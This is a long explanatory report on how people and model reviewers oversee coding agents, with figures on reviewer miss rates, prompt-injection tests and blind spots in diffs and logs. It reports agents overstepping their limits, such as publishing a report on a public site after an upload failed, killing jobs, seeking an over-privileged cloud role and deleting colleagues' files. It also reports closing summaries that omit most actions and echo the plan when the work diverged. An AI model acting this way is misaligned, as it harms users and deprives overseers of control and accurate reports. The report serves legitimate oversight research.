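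All of these results are self-reports. Respondents may misremember what they did or overstate how careful they were, and they may mean different things by "close review". Approving a familiar, low-risk request without studying it can also be sensible. The survey had no question about saved allow-rules, which determine how many requests a developer sees. It therefore shows that people often have one of the two habits without the other, but not how many harmful actions they let through.

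### Harms that never appear in a diff

Git, which most teams use to track code changes, compares two versions of a set of files, so the comparison leaves out anything the agent did elsewhere. Anthropic describes three such actions by its internal agents that its model reviewer blocked. One agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to stop processes on about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. A third needed permission to read billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

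If these actions had gone ahead, an engineer who later read every changed line of code might have found nothing wrong. Reviewing the plans would probably not have helped either, at least with the report, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

| What the agent does | Approved plan | Diff | Log of tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the expiry check | Only if the plan is very detailed | Shows it | Shows it |
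| Publishes a report on a public site after an upload fails | Unlikely to show it | Does not show it | Shows it |
| Stops other people's running jobs | Unlikely to show it | Does not show it | Shows it |
| Reads a password file | Unlikely to show it | Shows it only if the password ends up in the code | Shows it |
| Runs an existing script that sends data to an outside server | May name the script | Does not show it | Shows the command, but not necessarily what the script did |

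Some harmful actions are also hard to recognize without knowing what the user wanted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes saved data while cleaning up after a session. The deletion looks like routine cleanup, so a reviewer has to compare it with the user's requirements to see whether the user needed the data.

### The agent's own report leaves most of it out

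People who want to know what an agent did often start with its closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. When given only the message and asked to reconstruct what types of action the agent had taken, a model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

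Summaries have to leave out some of what an agent did, but agents' summaries were no more complete in sessions where the user later had to correct the work. A thorough-looking report is therefore not a sign that the work needs less checking.

The study also found that the further agents strayed from their plans, the more their closing messages resembled the plan and the less they resembled the actual work. A developer who approved the plan is therefore most likely to get the message they expect when the agent has done something else. The finding concerns the types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, and their order. It doesn't show that agents lied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often agents made false claims, but they drew no conclusion because the model they used to judge the claims accepted many that a person reading the same log rejected.

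A log of tool calls is better evidence because the surrounding program writes it as the agent works. It is unclear how many people read these logs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of practitioners said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, while 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions. Glancing at a trace on the screen would count as checking in the first survey, but probably not as logging or auditing in the second. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees mostly skimmed such records when they looked at them at all.

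### What can a log still put right?

A log of what an agent did is sometimes enough to repair the damage. If the agent changed code, a developer can restore the old version. If it deleted a database, the log shows what is missing, but restoring it requires a backup. If it exposed a password, replacing the password helps only if nobody has used it yet. If it published a confidential report, the company can take the report down, but people who read it will still know what it said. An email to the wrong person can't be undone either, but a sender who knows about it can warn the people affected.

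How soon somebody looks often determines which of these repairs are still possible. The January break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests left records, but the company didn't find it for half a year, and the records protected nobody in that time. At Manji's company, by contrast, session transcripts revealed even a change to the approval rules that lasted only ten seconds, which nobody could have found by checking the settings afterwards.

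Developers seem to want better records than they now keep. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 35% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked to see more of what the agent does and why, and in 19% they asked for ways to limit or undo the damage from mistakes. One person wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".

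## What changes when a model approves actions in place of the person?

A model reviewer stops clearly dangerous commands far more often than people do. It does much worse when the danger depends on something the user meant but never wrote down. Many of an agent's actions also run without review, because Anthropic and OpenAI send their reviewers only the kinds of action they consider risky.

### How Claude Code decides

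In auto mode, Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides what happens. Anthropic documents this order, with some exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow-rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from sensitive ones such as Claude Code's own settings.
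3. It sends everything else to the model reviewer, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5.

One exception is a command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. If Claude Code detects such a command in a terminal session, it prompts the user for approval and blocks the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

In the login task, the agent deletes the expiry check by editing a file in the working folder. The edit passes at the second step, so the reviewing model never receives it. Anthropic exempts these edits from review because developers can check them later through version control. If the agent then pushes the change to the shared repository, the reviewing model receives a request, but its default rules allow ordinary pushes.

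When Claude Code sends the review request itself, rather than leaving the review to Anthropic's servers, the reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision, and it withholds the results because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. A version that received only tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

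Withholding results from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The review has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

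### What the user can and cannot approve

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer applies its rules in order of strictness. By default, it blocks the agent from sending sensitive data to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A clear request overrides most other rules. The reviewer normally blocks a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't lift that block, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Such a request normally covers one action, so the agent can't treat it as permission for the next.

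When an action is blocked, the agent usually gets the name of the rule and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. Permission prompts return only after repeated blocks. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, Claude Code refuses the action. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users therefore lose both the approval prompts and some of the conversations in which they might have discovered that the agent had misunderstood them.

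### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, handles only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere on the computer.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What runs without review | Reading, edits in the working folder, and commands covered by narrow allow-rules | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
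| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, most tool calls and the project's instructions | A short transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| After repeated blocks | Permission prompts return | Codex ends the turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can approve a retry, but some rules still hold | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again |

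Codex's reviewer can also look things up for itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Neither company's reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to show how much work automatic review saves the user. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

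In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure implies a false-block rate of 0.9%, but only if the users were right to approve those requests. If a user and the reviewer both approved a dangerous request, the test would count that as a success.

### The 800 commands that people approved

Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands that 1,053 testers had seen in an experiment, so the reviewer's decisions can be compared directly with theirs. The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining values in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

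| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the model or the person could stop a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone would stop 937, so the person adds only 0.6 percentage points. The remaining 110 commands would get past both.

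People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the model missed. They would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. If every trial were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. This suggests that people and the model miss similar cases, perhaps because some commands look less dangerous than others. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one difficult command shown to many testers could account for most of the 116.

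The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If every block went to a person, and people decided as these testers did, they would overrule 800 of the 937 blocks. Only 137 commands (13%) would be stopped, even though the same two reviewers had examined them. People would probably examine a command more carefully if they knew a reviewer had blocked it, but the experiment didn't test this.

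Interpreting the 89% also requires a false-block rate, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer would have blocked the testers' harmless commands. The closest available figure is the 0.4% from its employees' sessions, which comes from an earlier version of the reviewer.

### Fewer serious harms in real sessions?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. According to Anthropic, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

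These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag manual and auto mode sessions alike. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions in both modes, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either mode.

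Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still opt-in. People who expect trouble may prefer manual approval. The engineer at Gusto, for example, checks each call on production systems, and his sessions could cause serious harm more easily than sessions spent fixing tests. But people who adopted auto mode early may have trusted it with bigger jobs. The published figures don't show which effect was stronger.

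The model that graded the harm may also miss the same things as the model that reviewed the actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The August change of default allows a better comparison because it moved many people to auto mode without their asking. Anthropic could compare their sessions before and after the change.

Tests with deliberate attacks are less affected by such selection. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

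In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but the reviewer had almost nothing to stop, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the reviewer and prompts turned off. For Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which includes the sandbox.

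### Independent tests with vague requests

The reviewers did far worse when outside researchers gave the agents vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but doesn't specify exactly what the agent may touch.

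Overall, 81.0% of the actions that went too far got through, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits that never went to the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, which came from a different kind of work.

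Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on three coding agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%, and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

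In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved. The benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit in the request. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer could only have guessed it.

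Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

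The measure *d*, used earlier, shows how well a reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The score for Claude Code's reviewer went from roughly zero to about 3.5. Yan's human participants scored about 1.8, though on very different requests.

Using a more powerful model as the reviewer helped much less. Codex's and Qwen Code's misses didn't fall. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

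The extra sentence also changed what the agents did, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the scope stated. For these tasks, a clear request helped more than any reviewer. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the restriction themselves, and the study didn't test incomplete or incorrect restrictions.

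### Is the model a good replacement?

The strongest evidence for replacing the person is that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer, while the model's catch rate stayed flat. The model is also not under pressure to finish the work by a deadline. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about the agent, whose training to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to judge the agent's actions.

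A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still be inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times with the original requests, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A weakness in a widely used reviewer also affects everyone who relies on it, while one developer's lapse affects one project. Supporters can reply that a company can also fix such a weakness for everyone, as Anthropic partly did after Apollo's tests, whereas no update can make developers read more carefully.

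A more serious objection is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. The two models often come from the same company and may interpret a vague request in the same way. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had approved, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, and so fail to stop an agent that had misread the request in the same way.

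The user knows what they meant, which is the information that was missing in AmPermBench. In the table of 1,053 commands, people added only 0.6 points to the model, but knowing their own intentions gave the testers no advantage there because the planted commands had nothing to do with anything they wanted. An attentive user would probably add more on a vague task of their own. None of these studies measured that, and the benefit would still depend on the user reading the prompt.

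People also disagree about who should decide what counts as dangerous. The companies write the default rules and can change them in an update. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, auto mode once blocked all direct pushes to a repository's main branch and later allowed them by default. Some teams would consider that change a reasonable convenience, while others would consider it the loss of a checkpoint. OpenAI's criteria leave room for a similar dispute. OpenAI says its reviewer can approve low-risk actions without specific authorization. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

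When a model approves actions, its rules are written down, which makes them easier to inspect than a tired developer's criteria. Users can display Anthropic's default rules and read OpenAI's policy in its public code. Both companies also let organizations add their own rules, but in Claude Code, an exception that a developer adds can override one of the organization's ordinary block rules.

Finally, handing approvals to a model changes the user's job. They may get a prompt about an action after hours of unattended work they haven't followed. But they get far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them deserve attention. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a model that misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones blocks about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find harm in one case out of six instead of one in a thousand,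 so the rarity of harmful actions should be much less of a problem.

Yan's experiment suggests that this may not be enough. In the group with model review, blocking all ten actions that the model referred to people would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions that the tasks required. Participants approved nearly nine in ten of these required actions, but undid almost half of the model's good decisions by approving overreach.

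Whether letting a model approve actions improves safety depends on what it replaces. People who had turned off every approval prompt gain a check. Anthropic has called its auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads each command, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can combine model approval with personal review by setting ask rules, which require a person's approval for a few commands. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous commands outright, so the model never decides on them.

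## Why can a series of reasonable removals leave nobody checking?

A team that removes one checkpoint can usually justify it by pointing to the ones that remain. That argument gets weaker with every removal, because fewer people are left to catch errors.

### The cost depends on what is left

If a harmful action has to pass several checkpoints, the chance that it gets past all of them is

*P* = (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) … (1 − *c*ₙ),

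where each *c* is a checkpoint's catch rate for the harmful actions that earlier checkpoints missed.

Suppose a coding team has four checkpoints. A developer catches 14% of harmful actions by answering permission prompts, 25% of the rest by watching the session, and 30% of what still remains by reading the diff. A colleague who approves the merge then catches 40% of those that are left. The first rate is close to the one in Anthropic's experiment with testers, and the other three are invented.

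| Catch rates of the remaining checkpoints | Harmful actions that get through | Increase over the previous row | If half of all harmful actions fool everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14%, 25%, 30%, 40% | 27.1% | | 51% |
| 25%, 30%, 40% | 31.5% | 16% | 52% |
| 30%, 40% | 42% | 33% | 54% |
| 40% | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The first removal raises the share of harmful actions that get through by 4.4 percentage points, which many teams would accept to end constant prompts. No single removal doubles that share, but all four together multiply it by 3.7.

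A checkpoint matters more when there are fewer others. Removing the permission prompts first adds 4.4 points, but removing them last would add 14. Assessing each removal separately therefore underestimates the total effect. If four managers each calculated the effect of removing only their own checkpoint, they would correctly get about 4, 9, 12 and 18 points, which add up to 43, but removing all four adds 73.

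These figures hold only if the checkpoints miss different things, but reviewers often miss the same ones. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the model reviewer had missed. The last column of the table shows what would happen if half of all harmful actions looked so normal that nobody caught them, while each checkpoint caught the other half at twice its usual rate. Each checkpoint would still have the same catch rate if tested alone, but the four together would let through 51% of harmful actions. The first three removals would seem to do little harm, and the team might conclude that the last checkpoint was useless too, but removing it would add 40 percentage points to the share let through.

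Removing a checkpoint can also change how well people review at the remaining ones. A merge reviewer who knows that nobody else has read the code may read it more carefully, but one who has taken on a colleague's work has less time for each change. If the merge reviewer's catch rate fell from 40% to 20% after the first two removals, 56% of harmful actions would get through instead of 42%.

Replacing people with a model can make the pipeline safer. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, so on its own it would let through 11%, less than the four human checkpoints in the example would let through. But that advantage can disappear when the user's request is vague.

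### A test car with one operator

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator to take over at that point.

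The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward it about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber had done without several other safeguards, and it had a reason for each decision.

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Uber's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second operator in the car | Merged the two jobs into one in September and October 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to log events, and Uber could run more cars |
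| The collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car | Had them switch off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands |
| Hard braking by Uber's own software | Delayed it by one second, and ruled it out if it could no longer prevent the crash | The delay left time to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over |

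Any of these might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom tested the standard car on a closed course and also found that it would avoid the pedestrian or slow down considerably.

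The second operator's main job was to monitor the car's path on a laptop and log unusual events. According to the NTSB, this person also provided another chance to spot hazards and reminded the driver to do their job. It would have been harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. Once the second operator was removed, the remaining one also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, which probably weakened the remaining check. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators.

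Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had travelled the route 73 times with the automation driving, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

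The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough. Drivers in takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average, so the margin was small even for someone watching the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's braking now stayed on, because engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radar and decided which braking command took priority. The technical reasons for switching it off had been real, but the companies solved the problem within nine months of the crash.

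This is a single accident, and it doesn't exactly fit the pattern of successive removals. Supervisors had never watched the videos closely, for example, so Uber had no regular check to remove. The case also can't show how often companies take similar risks without anybody dying.

### Drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that safeguards tend to wear away in any organization under pressure to cut costs. He drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

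In his account, people have much freedom in how they work, within three limits. The company has to stay solvent, the workload has to be bearable, and the work has to be safe enough to avoid an accident. Managers push for efficiency to keep the company solvent, and workers look for easier methods to keep the workload bearable. Both pressures move the work toward the limit of safety. People constantly try small variations, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

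Having several safeguards hides this movement, because when someone skips one, the others usually prevent an accident. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what others have already skipped, just as removing the permission prompts is riskier when they are the last checkpoint left. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments and companies made the decisions about truck loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to work cost-effectively, and none could see how the decisions combined. He concluded that under such pressure, defenses are "likely to degenerate systematically through time".

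The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. They analyzed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. These engineers saw the warning signs but changed their idea of what was acceptable, whereas the people in Rasmussen's account move toward a limit they can't see.

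Both accounts rely heavily on disasters, so they can't show how often organizations drift and then correct themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a simulation. This shows that the pressures Rasmussen described could cause drift, but it isn't evidence about real organizations.

### Does this describe teams that use agents?

The time saved by removing a checkpoint is obvious the same day, but the cost can be almost impossible to notice. Suppose 10 harmful actions a year enter the four-checkpoint pipeline. Removing the permission prompts raises the number that get through from about 2.7 to 3.2 a year. If such actions occur at random, with average yearly numbers *x* before a change and *y* after it, the difference reaches two standard errors (a common threshold for ruling out chance) after about

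*T* = 4(*x* + *y*)/(*y* − *x*)²

years of records on each side of the change. For the first removal, that is about 120 years before and 120 years after. For the last one, which raises the number from 6 to 10, it is four years on each side. Even this assumes that the team discovers every harmful action that gets through. Anthropic took half a year to discover the first break-in during its cybersecurity tests.

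Some of the evidence about agents fits Rasmussen's account well. Most projects at organizations that build AI kept formal code review, but their reviewers now comment far less, so they may be catching fewer problems. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy showed no sign of adding other safeguards to compensate. At Manji's company, scripts repeatedly lifted the approval rule under an exception meant for emergencies, which resembles the normalization of deviance.

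Other evidence doesn't fit a steady drift away from human oversight. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default deliberately and announced the change, although many users had been gradually turning off prompts before then. In one of the larger studies of code review, human review of agent pull requests recovered after mid-2025.

The boundary also moves as agents improve. Newer agents often make fewer mistakes, whereas the shuttle's seals did not become steadily more reliable, so a team can drop a checkpoint and be no closer to an accident than before. The team can also use up the safety margin gained from better agents by giving them more or riskier work. Drift therefore seems to explain why people gradually pay less attention at a checkpoint better than it explains why vendors remove one.

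### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals, once they end up in training data, could also change how agents present their work. Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. A tired reviewer, however, may approve a poor plan because the explanation sounds fluent. If developers count both approvals and completed tasks as successes, training could favor confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim. These changes would make the next reviewer even less careful. A model might also learn which problems reviewers are unlikely to inspect.

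This could happen without any developer intending it, but careless approvals alone would not cause it. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of harmless actions and 86% of dangerous ones, roughly the rates Anthropic reported for ordinary users and for its testers, respectively. A dangerous action is then 11 percentage points less likely to be approved. Late in a session, when testers approved 95% of dangerous commands, the difference is only 2 points, so the feedback is weaker but still favors the harmless action.

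Training would favor the dangerous action only if something accompanying it gained more approvals than the danger lost. If a confident summary raised approval by 3 percentage points, reviewers late in a session would approve a dangerous action with a confident summary 98% of the time, more often than a harmless action described cautiously. They would approve a harmless action with an equally confident summary even more often. The risk is therefore greatest when an agent can sound confident only by leaving out the problem.

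Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and have not measured it. One objection to their wider argument, that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them, is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already running, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The app store experiment supports their argument about approvals, because the students refused fewer forbidden apps after three weeks of practice. Their evidence of broader harm to people's thinking is weaker. It includes recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent.

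Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but they point out that explanations also require attention and can make people trust an agent too much. In one of the small studies of web agents, a clearer display left people more confident in their wrong answers. Better displays also can't solve the problems caused by long sessions or by reviewers who don't know the subject.

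A more ambitious objection is that future agents will be so well aligned with what people want that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that users' preferences are a poor guide because users like fluent and agreeable answers. They add that developers are relying more on feedback from other models, so human feedback is less able to correct mistakes. But this shift weakens their argument, since careless human approvals can do less damage if training uses fewer of them.

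### When approval is only a signature

According to Rasmussen, it is easy after an accident to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and so to blame human error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

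The Tempe operator fits this description only partly. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. She chose to break the rule against phones, and she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a task that humans are, in the NTSB's words, "very poor" at, and had removed the colleague who might have helped her.

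A person whose approval is only a formality may have had much less control than the record suggests. Agents approved changes through Manji's account. If one of those changes had deleted the login check, the record would have listed Manji as the approver, even though Manji might never have seen it.

Someone in that position would lack the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, but may still be responsible for letting agents use their account. Managers may share that responsibility if they set a workload that made real review impossible. Investigators who check only whose name is on the approval would miss both the agents' use of the account and the workload.

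Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has criticized laws that rely on human oversight to make such algorithms safe. Green argues that people often can't do what these laws ask of them, so the laws can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame from the institution that chose it to the people who operate it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. A company that applied this standard to coding agents would first need to measure its reviewers' catch rate. If the rate were near 14%, the company could not rely on permission prompts alone.

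### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires more than a signature, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

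People overseeing AI agents must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of incidents were no more careful than those who had not.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer meets the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act but defeats its purpose. It may not even meet the wording, which requires oversight to be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this requirement applies to agents classified as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. It adds that the Act's monitoring duty for organizations that use these systems is passive. They have to observe the system and suspend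 it when serious risks arise.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay was partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by that month.

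Article 14 will probably not cover most coding agents even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agents to the rules they trigger. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. For coding agents, the paper lists the Act's transparency rules and, if the code goes into products with digital elements, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but no high-risk category. If a coding agent wrote the recruitment software, Article 14 would govern how people oversee the finished system in use, not whether a developer had read the code the agent wrote.

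Article 14 requires a second person only when a remote biometric identification system identifies somebody. At least two qualified people must then separately confirm the match before the organization acts on it, though uses such as policing and border control may be exempt. Companies can decide whether anyone reviews a coding agent's changes a second time, just as Uber could decide whether to use a second operator.

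## What keeps a human reviewer able to catch errors?

A company can help its reviewers catch errors by sending them fewer requests, testing them with planted errors, giving them practice without the agent, or making them think before they approve. It can also change the job so that a slow or careless answer does less harm. Airports have used planted errors for years and recorded the results. The evidence for most of the other remedies comes from short experiments, and few researchers have tried them on people who supervise agents.

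### Asking less often

At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a developer with an hour a day can review 225 ordinary permission prompts (16 seconds each) or 109 of the most helpful ones (33 seconds each). If the agent sends more than that, the developer has less time for each prompt.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this trade-off. A program called a guard gives each agent action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the others go to a person. The share of harmful requests that the person catches depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

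*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

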